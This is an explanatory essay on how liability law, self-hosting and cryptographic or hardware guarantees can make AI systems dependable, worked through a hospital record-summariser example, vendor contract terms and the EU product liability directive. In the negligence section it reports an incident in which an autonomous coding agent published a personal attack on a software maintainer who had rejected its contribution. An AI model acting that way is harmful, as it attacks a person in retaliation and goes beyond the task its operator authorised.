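# Legal liability, self-hosting and technical guarantees as safeguards for AI systems

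## Three ways to make an AI system's behaviour dependable

Assurance means having good reason to rely on an AI system to behave as required. Someone who depends on a system that others built can seek assurance through three safeguards. Legal liability makes another party pay when the system fails. Self-hosting means running the system on hardware that its user controls. A technical guarantee is a mathematical proof, or a signed statement from protected hardware, that the system has some stated property.

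Legal liability and technical guarantees have a long history outside AI. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier names four things that induce people to act in a trustworthy way: morals, reputation, laws and security technologies. He says laws and security technologies scale better than the other two because they let strangers cooperate. Self-hosting instead reduces the number of strangers the user has to rely on.

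A hospital might want an AI system to summarise patient records because they are long and take time to review. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that clinical notes grew 60% longer in a decade and that clinicians spend over five minutes reviewing a single patient's chart. The system would pass the notes to a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write replies to written requests, and would show the doctor a short summary. The doctor then treats the patient partly based on that summary, so a wrong or missing line can injure the patient, who had no say in choosing the software.

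### The hospital's options

The hospital can sign a contract with a vendor that runs the model on its own machines. The hospital sends records over an API (a connection through which one program sends requests to another), and the contract sets out what the vendor owes if things go wrong. Contract law enforces promises between the parties that made them. CALI's open textbook chapter *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* explains that tort law covers civil wrongs between people who may never have agreed on anything, such as a driver and a pedestrian, and that its typical remedy is money. The patient has no contract with the vendor and would have to sue it in tort, for instance under product liability, a producer's duty to compensate for harm that a defective product causes.

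Most patients would probably sue the hospital rather than the developer. NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, written for the English public hospitals whose negligence claims it handles, calls this "far more likely". It therefore advises hospitals to require that manufacturers hold adequate indemnity cover, and to write into the contract a clear way to recover their losses. An indemnity is a contractual promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. A liability cap is a contractual limit on the damages one party can owe the other. Under such a contract, the hospital compensates the patient and then claims the sum back from the vendor, up to the cap.

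For this to work, the hospital needs a solvent defendant and a working court. The defendant must still be solvent at the time of judgment, which may be years away. NHS Resolution warns that harm from some AI devices may not become apparent for several years. The court also needs evidence, but developers often hold the system logs and performance data that a hospital would need to explain a failure, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green.

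Alternatively, the hospital can run a model itself. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn inputs into outputs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall weights once they are public. The report treats this as a policy problem, but it also means that no developer can take away the hospital's copy.

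The university hospital in Magdeburg, Germany, has done this, though its system is a general assistant for staff, not a dedicated record summariser. Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model*, describe a single server with one Nvidia H100, a specialised AI processor. It runs a 90-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and had 322 registered users at the time of their survey. Such a hospital relies on the competence of its own staff, who must choose the model, secure the server, test the answers and notice when something has gone wrong.

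Partial self-hosting is also possible. Stanford's hospital system built ChatEHR, software that fetches a patient's record and sends it to a language model. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a way to keep control within the institution, which can swap one model for another. But Stanford still calls models through APIs for its automated tasks and pays per request, so it does not self-host in the strict sense of running the model itself.

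The remaining option leaves the model with the vendor but requires technical evidence. A vendor that wants to keep its weights secret first publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights that would expose any later change to them. When the hospital sends a record, the vendor returns the summary with a proof that the committed model produced it. This is a zero-knowledge proof, which means the hospital can check that the computation was correct without learning its private inputs, in this case the weights. *zkComposer* (2026) describes this exchange and adds that generating the proof takes substantially more computation than ordinary use of the model.

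Attestation, a related but less demanding method, is a signed statement from protected hardware about which code it is running. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), an architecture document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, divides the procedure into roles. An attester, here the vendor's server, produces signed evidence about its own state. A verifier checks that evidence against a policy. A relying party, here the hospital, uses the result to decide whether to go ahead. In one of the document's examples, a healthcare system refuses to send records to a machine not known to be in a good state.

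So the hospital relies on mathematics in one case and on hardware in the other, and the hardware depends more on people. Song (2026) observes in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation shifts trust to the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and to the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical side effects.

Both techniques address which model or program ran, not whether it behaves well. A guarantee about behaviour needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. For a system that summarises patient records, the specification could require that every drug dose in the summary also appears in the record. A requirement that the summary leave out nothing important is much harder to make precise, partly because, as Kahl and colleagues remark, emergency doctors and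 primary care doctors look for different things in the same patient's notes.

### Compensating, deterring and preventing

The safeguards also act at different times. Liability compensates victims after harm occurs, but the prospect of paying changes behaviour beforehand. ARI's *AI Liability Report The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this approach a "stick" that both deters harm and provides a remedy for victims. Either effect can occur without the other. If an insurer compensates a patient in full and the vendor's premium stays the same, the vendor may change nothing. A vendor that fears a lawsuit may test its product thoroughly even if no patient ever collects.

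Liability gives a vendor a financial reason to fix a flaw only if the damages it expects to pay exceed the cost of the fix. Suppose a flaw in the summariser has a 2% chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a test that would remove the flaw costs $150,000 a year. A vendor that expects to pay for all the harm has expected damages of 0.02 × $10 million = $200,000 a year, so it buys the test. If it expects injured patients to recover only half their losses, its expected damages fall to $100,000 and the test costs more than it saves. Even with full recovery, a vendor that considers only its own costs would leave the flaw in place if the test cost $250,000. That outcome is acceptable in principle under tort law, whose goal, according to the CALI textbook, is an optimal level of safety rather than protection against every possible risk.

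Self-hosting removes the hospital's dependence on a vendor. Once the hospital has installed its own copy of the model, the vendor cannot raise its price, alter it or switch it off. Self-hosting does not provide compensation, and the weights are the same as those on the developer's website.

A technical guarantee prevents failures, but only those its definition covers. If the hospital's software rejects every summary that arrives without a valid proof, a summary from the wrong model never reaches a doctor. In Song's design, the vendor's machines build the proof in the background after the response is complete, so the hospital prevents this failure only if it waits for the proof before showing the doctor the summary. Otherwise, it will discover the failure after the doctor has seen it.

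A buyer can combine safeguards. Two safeguards are substitutes if having one lowers the value of adding the other, and complements if having one raises that value.

### Six failures

What a safeguard is worth depends on what goes wrong. Six kinds of failure cover most of what the hospital has to fear.

1. The provider serves something other than what it promised. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that advertises a model with 70 billion parameters and answers with one of 8 billion, by intention or by accident. This is model substitution. Song lists subtler versions that also save the provider money, among them coarser number formats, skipped layers, a cached answer to a similar request and a shortened context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). For a record summariser the shortened window could be the nastiest, since whole years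 of notes might drop out while the summary still reads well. A provider may also cheat on only some requests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes such partial substitution as invisible in any single response.

2. Data leak. Patient records reach people who should not have them, through a break-in, a careless employee or a use the patient never allowed. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, a study at a Swiss hospital, notes that leading commercial models store or process data externally, often in conflict with patient data protection. Lawsuits have begun. The consultancy EisnerAmper describes one over AI tools that record consultations, in which the plaintiffs want consent at every encounter and a way to have data deleted.

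3. The provider refuses, changes or withdraws the service. Stanford's team plans for this: it reruns the tests for each automated task whenever a developer updates or retires the model underneath. The opposite trouble also occurs, when a vendor fails to change something its customer has outgrown. In August and September 2024 the doctors in Kahl and colleagues' study at UC San Diego were testing a summariser that still ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023, because that was what the vendor supplied. It could handle only 8,192 tokens (word fragments) of input and output together, and 27 of the doctors' comments concerned technical limits of this kind.

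4. The promised model behaves badly towards its user. Nobody has swapped or stolen anything, and the summary is still wrong. Shah and colleagues estimate 0.73 hallucinations per ChatEHR summary, meaning statements with no support in the record, and 1.60 inaccuracies, meaning statements that contradict it. At UC San Diego, written feedback on 147 summaries mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinations or errors five times. One summary called a patient's narrowed heart valve "moderate" where the cardiologist had written "severe".

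5. The system harms outsiders, people who neither bought it nor operate it. The patient with the narrowed valve is the nearest example. The doctor who reads "moderate" has received a bad product; the patient who then goes without treatment has suffered an injury. A single error can thus be two failures, with two different claimants. Outsiders can also be much further away, as when someone uses a general-purpose model to attack a stranger's computers.

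6. The harm exceeds what anyone can pay. One mistreated patient is a claim of ordinary size. But Kahl and colleagues expect the tool they tested, which applies one standard prompt everywhere, to produce similar results in other hospitals across the country, and a dangerous flaw would spread the same way. A company unable to pay the damages a court could award is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters it only in part.

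It is hard to tell how often the fourth failure happens. The highest figure comes from a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues on a summariser from Epic, a large supplier of record software, in a seven-hospital system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), an automated detector flagged 11.79% of about 40,000 statements as hallucinated, and the tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The researchers had validated the detector against doctors on only five summaries, so the percentage should be read with some caution. Related tools also have problems. Stanciuc's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (2026) reports on 27 AI note-taking products used in England, none of which has regulated status as a medical device.

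Doctors also make mistakes in summaries, and they do not always write better ones than AI. *Study: AI could make docs' work easier and better* (Spangler, 2026) describes research at Stony Brook University in which AI wrote simpler and more concise post-hospital care plans than doctors did.

### Narrow tools and frontier models

A narrow tool is an AI system built for one bounded task with known inputs and outputs. A teaching case in NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes a fictional one called VitalSign. Every 15 minutes, it scans 60 factors in a patient's record and alerts the nurse if it predicts a risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) of 25% or more. It misses a patient with unusual baseline readings. The failure is serious but easy to describe, because the tool should have sent an alert and didn't.

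A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts models trained for one domain, which might drive a car or diagnose a disease but not both, with the versatile "foundation models" inside frontier systems. These can act as chatbots, programmers or research assistants, and increasingly as agents that carry out plans of their own. Ramakrishnan notes that in April 2026 Anthropic announced that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious security holes, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A hospital that asked such a model to summarise a record would be using only a small part of what it can do.

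The record summariser therefore falls between the two. It has one job, but its input is years of free text, its output can be almost any sentence, and it may run on a frontier model. At Stanford, the method of testing depended heavily on how the task was framed. Shah and colleagues could test the model on tasks with a fixed prompt and fixed data by assembling cases with answers that clinicians had checked. They concluded that no set of benchmarks could anticipate every use of the chat window, where staff may ask anything about a patient, so they instead analysed logs of real conversations, collected complaints and told users to verify the output before acting on it.

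## What AI vendors promise and exclude in their contracts

Stanford tells its staff to verify chatbot output before acting on it, and AI vendors write much the same duty into their contracts. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers are responsible for deciding whether an output suits their purpose and must warn their own users to check factual statements independently. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to exercise their own professional judgement and never to rely mainly on the output.

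These clauses matter when the hospital seeks compensation from the vendor for a loss. The hospital must identify a promise, prove that the vendor broke it, and prove that the breach caused the loss. Exclusions and a liability cap then reduce the award, which the hospital still has to collect, and the claim can fail at any of these steps.

### From promise to payment

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is or will be true. If it is false, the customer can usually claim without proving that the vendor was careless. In the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects, but expressly declines to promise accuracy. Anthropic warrants that it has authority to enter the contract and that doing so breaks none of its own corporate rules, but supplies outputs "as is". If a hospital uses a model whose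 output describes severe narrowing of a heart valve as "moderate", Anthropic has broken no warranty, and OpenAI has broken one only if the hospital can find a passage in the documentation that the service failed to match.

A service-level agreement is a promise about measured performance, usually the share of time that a service is available. If the vendor misses the target, the customer usually gets a credit against a later bill. Availability of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. An availability promise is fairly easy to enforce because both sides can log an outage, but a summariser can meet it even if its summaries about heart valves are wrong all month.

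Even if the hospital obtains a better promise, it must still notice a breach and prove it. Anthropic promises not to train models on a business customer's data, and OpenAI promises not to do so without the customer's explicit agreement. Both promises are clear, but a hospital has almost no way to detect a breach from outside. OpenAI lets customers request its independent audit reports once a year, but these cover security controls, so they would not help the hospital show which model wrote a summary or why the summary was wrong.

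To prove its loss, the hospital must compare what happened with what would have happened had the vendor kept its promise. The injury occurs after a doctor has relied on the summary, so the vendor will probably argue that the doctor's failure to check it caused the harm. The verification clauses support that argument. They also conflict with the product's purpose, because a doctor who checks every line against the record saves little of the five minutes or more that a chart review takes.

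Vendors commonly exclude all liability for indirect losses, which are the later consequences of a breach, such as revenue that a clinic loses while it is closed. Direct losses follow naturally from the breach, such as the price of a service that did not work, but lawyers can argue at length about which losses are direct. Anthropic's exclusion covers lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying a replacement service, even if these losses were foreseeable.

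OpenAI and Anthropic both cap their remaining liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. OpenAI's exceptions to this cap include indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct, while Anthropic lists only indemnities. If OpenAI breaches its security duties and patient records leak, the hospital can claim indirect losses, but the cap still applies unless OpenAI's conduct was at least grossly negligent.

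OpenAI has since revised its agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that the new version took effect on January 1, 2026. According to its machine-written summary, *OpenAI Business Terms*, a customer can still recover at most 12 months' payments.

The last difficulty for a customer is collecting compensation. A customer with a complaint against Anthropic must first spend 45 days seeking an informal solution. It can then go to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for the rest. It also gives up the right to join a class action, so hospitals that suffer from the same flaw cannot use one to share the cost of proving it. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it could easily pay an award of ordinary size, but a small company that sells a summariser built on someone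 else's model may not be able to.

| | OpenAI (May 2025 agreement, with 2026 service terms) | Anthropic (commercial terms) |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty on outputs | None on accuracy; the service must match its documentation | None |
| Vendor indemnifies customer for | Intellectual property claims over the service and, for API and enterprise customers, its outputs | Intellectual property claims over paid use, training data and outputs |
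| Customer indemnifies vendor for | Claims over the customer's applications, its content, or use that breaches the agreement | Claims over the customer's inputs, or use that breaches Anthropic's policies |
| Cap | Payments in the previous 12 months | Fees in the previous 12 months |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, the customer's payment obligations | Indemnities |
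| Change and withdrawal | OpenAI may update the service; a customer that loses material functionality has five business days to choose to leave | Anthropic may change its terms or prices, or end the contract, on 30 days' notice |

Other companies use similar language. ConductAtlas' *Liability and Warranty Disclaimer for AI Outputs* counts such disclaimers on 285 of 352 platforms (81%), using an automated tracker. State of AI, an online wiki, attributes some older figures to the contract-data company TermScout: in March 2025, 88% of AI vendors capped their liability, 33% offered an intellectual property indemnity, and 17% of contracts warranted that the product would match its documentation. The wiki's figures are best treated as rough, because it also gives Anthropic's cap as the greater of six months' fees or $100, which conflicts with Anthropic's commercial terms.

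### The copyright exception

Vendors offer customers much more protection against copyright claims than against inaccurate output. If a publisher sues a customer because a model's output copies a protected text, OpenAI and Anthropic both promise to defend the case and pay any damages, without a cap. This may be because the vendor chose the training data and customers couldn't inspect it.

OpenAI withdraws this promise if the customer switched off a relevant filter or safety feature, altered the output, or should have known that the output was infringing. Anthropic excludes claims to the extent that they arise from combining its services with other companies' technology. This exclusion could matter to a hospital, because its summariser necessarily combines a model with record software.

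Microsoft makes a similar commitment for its Copilot assistant if customers use the built-in safeguards, according to 何 (2026), in *AI 代理人數據侵權風險轉嫁用戶 新創簽約須關注賠償條款*. Many vendors of AI agents offer less. 何 describes contracts that cover infringement only if the vendor knew about it, which customers can almost never prove, and contracts whose definition of the product excludes its training data and weights. Smaller vendors often say they cannot promise more because they do not control the underlying model. 何 suggests that their customers ask them to pass on whatever indemnity the model's developer gives the vendors.

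Uncapped promises can be expensive. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document a company submits to US regulators before it sells shares to the public. The filing discloses uncapped indemnities, as Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. It also discloses a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance did not fully cover. A vendor with that experience has good reason to cap its liability for other kinds of claim.

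The hospital owes indemnities too, and the cap doesn't apply to those either. Under OpenAI's agreement, a customer must cover claims related to any application it builds on the service, such as a record summariser. If an injured patient sued OpenAI, the hospital would on the face of it have to pay for OpenAI's defence and any damages. Anthropic's version covers claims related to the customer's inputs, which here are the patient's notes, except to the extent that Anthropic broke the law or the contract. Under these standard terms, the hospital would indemnify the manufacturer against an injured patient's claim, the reverse of what NHS Resolution advises.

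### A $2 million loss

Suppose a hospital pays a vendor $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year, for its summariser. The contract follows Anthropic's terms, except that the hospital has negotiated a promise that the software will read each patient's entire record. An update then makes the software skip older notes. The hospital loses $2 million: $1.3 million in compensation to patients, $400,000 in staff time to review the affected charts again, and $300,000 in revenue while a clinic is closed.

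The exclusion removes the lost revenue, which leaves $1.7 million. The vendor may argue that compensation to patients is also an indirect loss, which would leave $400,000. This dispute would not change what the hospital recovers, because the cap reduces either figure to $120,000, or 6% of the hospital's loss. If the update had come three months into the contract, the cap would have been only $30,000, the fees the hospital had paid by then.

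The claim might not be worth bringing. If the hospital has an even chance of proving the breach, the claim has an expected value of 0.5 × $120,000 = $60,000, but lawyers and expert witnesses could easily cost $80,000. If a publisher had instead sued the hospital for $2 million over copied text, and none of the exceptions applied, the vendor would owe the full sum.

The cap also weakens deterrence, because once a hospital's loss reaches $120,000, further harm to it adds nothing to what the vendor owes under the contract. The flaw described earlier has a 2% yearly chance of causing harm, and the test for it costs $150,000 a year. With the cap, the vendor expects to pay each hospital at most 0.02 × $120,000 = $2,400 a year under the contract. The test would save the vendor more than it costs only if the vendor had at least 63 such customers, the same flaw would harm them all, and each would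 recover the maximum.

There is still a reasonable case for caps. A vendor charges for the amount of text its model processes, but the losses depend on what doctors do with the result, which the vendor cannot control. If the vendor covered the whole $1.7 million of recoverable loss, it would expect to pay 0.02 × $1.7 million = $34,000 a year. It would have to raise its price by at least 28% to make up for this, and a hospital with good insurance might prefer the cheaper contract with a cap.

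Customers can also leave a vendor, and Anthropic's can do so at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). If a hospital leaves, the vendor loses $120,000 a year, far more than the $2,400 it expects to pay in damages, so the threat of losing customers may discipline vendors better than the threat of a claim. The threat of leaving works only if the hospital notices the problem and has an alternative. OpenAI customers who have committed to a minimum spend generally still owe the balance if the agreement ends, unless they terminate it for cause.

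### Terms for individuals

Private users can claim less and have less bargaining power. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover personal use of Claude.ai, with a separate version for consumers in the United Kingdom. ConductAtlas describes an effective liability cap of $100 for OpenAI's consumer services. Consumer law may override such a cap. ConductAtlas notes that it could be unenforceable in the EU and the UK, and that California courts have struck down caps in some consumer cases.

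Few people would go to court over $100 in any case. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (Amir, Chriki and Omer, 2026), a paper on AI tools that give legal advice, describes a traveller who is owed $50 for a cancelled flight and would have to pay a lawyer $500 to pursue it. Many of the companies behind these tools disclaim liability broadly and label the product "legal information" or "self-help", although in practice it advises people. Their customers often turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer, but they would need one to challenge the disclaimer.

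### Why good behaviour is hard to write down

Economists call a contract incomplete when it leaves some situations unaddressed. All contracts are incomplete to some degree, because nobody can foresee everything and each extra clause costs money to negotiate. The problem is worse for a general-purpose model, because a lawyer who tried to list its correct responses would have the same difficulty as the team that tested Stanford's chat window. A general clause such as "The model shall behave well" would not help, because an arbitrator could not apply it.

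AI agents make contractual protection less certain. OpenAI's terms make users responsible for whatever its personal agents, called dots, do for them, including purchases. But Anthropic has told investors that it is uncertain how far contracts will protect it when agents cause harm, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. If vendors are unsure whether these clauses will hold, customers cannot be sure of their own liability either.

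The stronger party usually decides what a contract leaves open. Anthropic can change its terms by posting an update and waiting 30 days, but a customer that wants a change needs a document signed by both parties. Courts often interpret an ambiguous clause against the party that wrote it, but under Anthropic's terms neither party counts as the drafter. Anthropic may also suspend service if legal obstacles would materially raise its costs, and it accepts no liability for the consequences.

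*Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) found similar imbalances through interviews with 71 people who build, supply or buy language model products. Small and medium-sized companies often depend on a model that a large developer trained and another firm adapted. The paper concludes that companies in such chains sometimes rely on a supplier they don't really trust, because they are unable to establish trust. A hospital at the end of the chain may have a contract only with the last supplier, which has accepted a cap on the previous supplier's liability.

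Another weakness is that "a contract only compensates you after the damage is done," as Sweeney (2026) writes in *Why enterprise AI buyers must demand proof before signing*. Her example is from 2011, when a big database supplier stopped developing software for a type of server that many companies used for their most important systems. The customers had contracts but no alternative to switch to. Some harm also cannot be undone. Blake (2026) observes in *AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%* that once a vendor has trained a model on confidential data, nobody can reliably remove that data from the model.

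### Terms that can work

A buyer with enough money or influence can negotiate changes to the standard terms. The US government, for instance, buys under a separate version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, adapted to its purchasing system. If the task is bounded, the parties can also agree on a promise that both can check.

For the record summariser, the vendor might promise that no more than 5% of summaries will contain a drug dose that is absent from the patient's record. Each quarter, two clinicians would compare a random sample of 200 summaries with the records. A vendor with an error rate of exactly 5% would average 10 bad summaries per sample, but the number would vary by chance, so the contract could treat 18 or more as a breach. That vendor would then fail about 1% of these checks. A vendor with a true error rate of 12% would fail about nine in ten.

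This makes a claim much easier, because the hospital can prove a breach from the sample, without the vendor's logs. The contract can also fix the remedy in advance, such as a refund of the quarter's fees and the right to leave, so the hospital need not prove what each error cost. For injuries to patients, the parties could agree on a separate cap of $2 million. In the worked example, the hospital would then recover the $1.3 million it paid to patients, if the contract defined that compensation as a direct loss or the arbitrator accepted it as one. The hospital would recover another $120,000 for the $400,000 in staff time, which would stay under the ordinary cap, for a total of $1.42 million.

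The hospital should also protect itself against changes to the model. Walter (2026), in *Your AI Contract Is Probably Not Addressing One Important Question*, recommends negotiating advance notice, a transition period on the existing version, data export in a usable format, and a right to terminate if a change seriously disrupts the business. With enough notice, the hospital could run the 200-summary test on the new version before any doctor saw its output.

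However, a measurable contract term covers only what is measured. The vendor could meet the limit on unsupported doses by having its summaries mention fewer doses. Doctors at UC San Diego complained about missing information far more often than about invented facts, so the hospital would also need a test for omissions. Clinicians would first have to agree on which facts a summary must include. Defining such requirements is feasible for a sepsis alarm or a discharge form but much harder for open-ended chat.

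The injured patient is not a party to these contracts. Anthropic's cap applies to negligence and product liability claims by its customer, but it cannot bind a patient who never agreed to it. The patient also ordinarily cannot enforce the 5% promise. The hospital and the vendor could give patients that right in the contract, but neither has much reason to.

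## How people harmed by AI can claim without a contract

If an AI summary describes a severely narrowed heart valve as "moderate" and the patient goes without treatment, the patient can sue the vendor in tort, either for negligence or under strict product liability. A negligence claim depends on how carefully the vendor acted. Under strict product liability, even a careful vendor is liable if a defect in its product caused the injury.

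### Proving negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove four things:

1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
3. Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach, and was a foreseeable kind of result.
4. Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law compensates.

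A common test of breach, set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, requires a precaution when it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. The flaw described earlier has an expected harm of $200,000 a year, so a vendor that skips a $150,000 test for it is negligent under Hand's formula. If the test costs $250,000, skipping it is reasonable, and an injured patient recovers nothing from the vendor in negligence.

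The patient can find the error by comparing the summary with the cardiologist's report, without knowing how the model works. The model's opacity makes it harder to show what a careful vendor would have done differently and whether that would have prevented the injury. Suppose a proper test had a 70% chance of catching the flaw, and a doctor with a correct summary had a 60% chance of treating the valve in time. If the two are independent, the chance that the missing test caused the injury is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would reject the claim, even though each step was probable on its own.

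Foreseeability is another difficulty, because a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce in reply to a new input (Yao 2026, *Acting with AI*). Some scholars answer that courts can look at the general type of failure, and false statements in a summary are a foreseeable type. Yao accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but thinks it leaves open how to divide the fault between the developer and the people who deploy and use the system.

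Yao's example is an incident from February 2026. A volunteer software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent wrote and published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had reportedly given it permission to blog and did not review the post. Yao proposes that courts read the log of instructions and actions to find the point at which the agent left the task its operator had authorised. This seems sensible, but it only works if someone kept the log and the victim can obtain it.

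### Proving a defect

Strict product liability removes the need to prove breach. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them.

American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a crack in a bottle. This category rarely fits an AI model, because every copy has the same weights. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a risk. To prove a design defect, claimants in many states must show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm.

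For the summariser, the alternative could be a small program that checks every "mild", "moderate" or "severe" in the summary against the original report and flags any mismatch. The patient's expert could describe this program without explaining why the model produced the wrong word. It would be harder to litigate over something important missing from the summary, because nobody has an equally simple program that detects such omissions.

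*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) explains that the law makes manufacturers pay for harm even without fault, because a manufacturer may be the only party that could have prevented it. The paper also describes a gap in this liability, using the example of an autonomous drone that causes damage on the ground when it makes an emergency landing to avoid a passenger aircraft. A court may struggle to call the drone defective because it did exactly what it should have done. A summariser that makes fewer mistakes than doctors do raises a similar problem, because its vendor can argue that one wrong summary does not make a product with a low error rate defective.

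### The EU's revised directive

The EU has rewritten its product liability rules partly because of such difficulties. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), 2024/2853, replaces a directive from 1985. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), product liability lawyers at Reed Smith, report that the new rules have been corrected to cover products placed on the market "after December 8", 2026. The European Parliament's summary of the act, *Liability for defective products*, gives the original wording, after December 9. The old rules continue to apply to earlier products.

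The directive treats software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. It exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

It also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and a vendor might argue that a wrong summary is only wrong information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The patient would reply that the defective product is the program that wrote the summary. That is probably the better reading, since the directive recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution", but courts have not yet decided this.

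Only natural persons have a right to compensation, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. A data leak, discrimination or a purely financial loss does not qualify by itself. The hospital in the $2 million example therefore couldn't recover its staff time or lost revenue this way. If it has compensated a patient, national law may let it take over the patient's claim. The directive forbids contractual limits on liability "in relation to the injured person", but it is unclear whether this would protect a hospital that had agreed to a cap and then taken over a patient's claim.

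#### What counts as a defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the vendor's instruction to verify every output would not be enough. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm that behaviour causes.

Two of the rules suit AI particularly well. If a product is meant to prevent harm, a court must consider its failure to do so, which would help a patient whose sepsis alarm failed to go off. A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of the same model version are identical, so one patient's successful case could help many others.

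#### Who has to pay

The patient can sue the company that sold the summariser and, if the model inside it was defective, the company that made the model. Each can be liable for the full amount, and they divide it between themselves. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A distributor becomes liable if it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient asking.

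The definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, so a hospital that builds its own summariser may become liable as a manufacturer. A hospital that only uses a vendor's software does not become liable in this way, though the patient can still sue it under national law.

A vendor cannot reduce what it owes the patient by pointing out that the doctor should have checked the summary. The directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the damage. The verification clauses in vendors' contracts therefore give them much less protection, at least against patients. The vendor could still argue that the defect played no part in the injury.

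#### Getting the evidence

The patient first has to present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which here might include the summary, the cardiologist's report and the medical history. The court can then order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and logs, and to present it in a form a layperson can follow. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who may read the documents.

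The patient still bears the burden of proof, but five presumptions lighten it:

- If the vendor fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes a defect.
- If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court presumes a defect. This includes software that lacks logging which the law requires.
- If an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, the court presumes a defect.
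- If the patient has established a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided the patient shows that what it presumes is likely.

The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions. The last presumption was written with machine learning in mind, and a patient can show that proof is too difficult without explaining how an AI system works. How much it helps will depend on the country. German courts ordinarily require a high degree of probability, so "likely" is a much easier standard to meet there. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so it may add little. If "likely" means more than half, a patient whose causal chain has an overall probability of 42% could fail even under the relaxed standard,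 and would do better with the presumption about typical damage.

A vendor also escapes liability if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available while it controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. That defence looks weak for invented facts in summaries, which researchers have studied for years, but could be stronger for behaviour that no developer has seen before. The patient has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The claim normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

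#### Which countries are ready

Each member state has to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. Lanphear and colleagues counted only three that had finished by September: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Portugal, had made no known progress.

Germany has since implemented the directive. Its parliament passed the law on October 8 and published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria closed a public consultation on November 12 but had no government bill before parliament by December 4. Late implementation leaves claimants worse off because they generally cannot invoke a directive directly against a private company. If Austria is late, its courts would have to apply the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as the wording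 allows.

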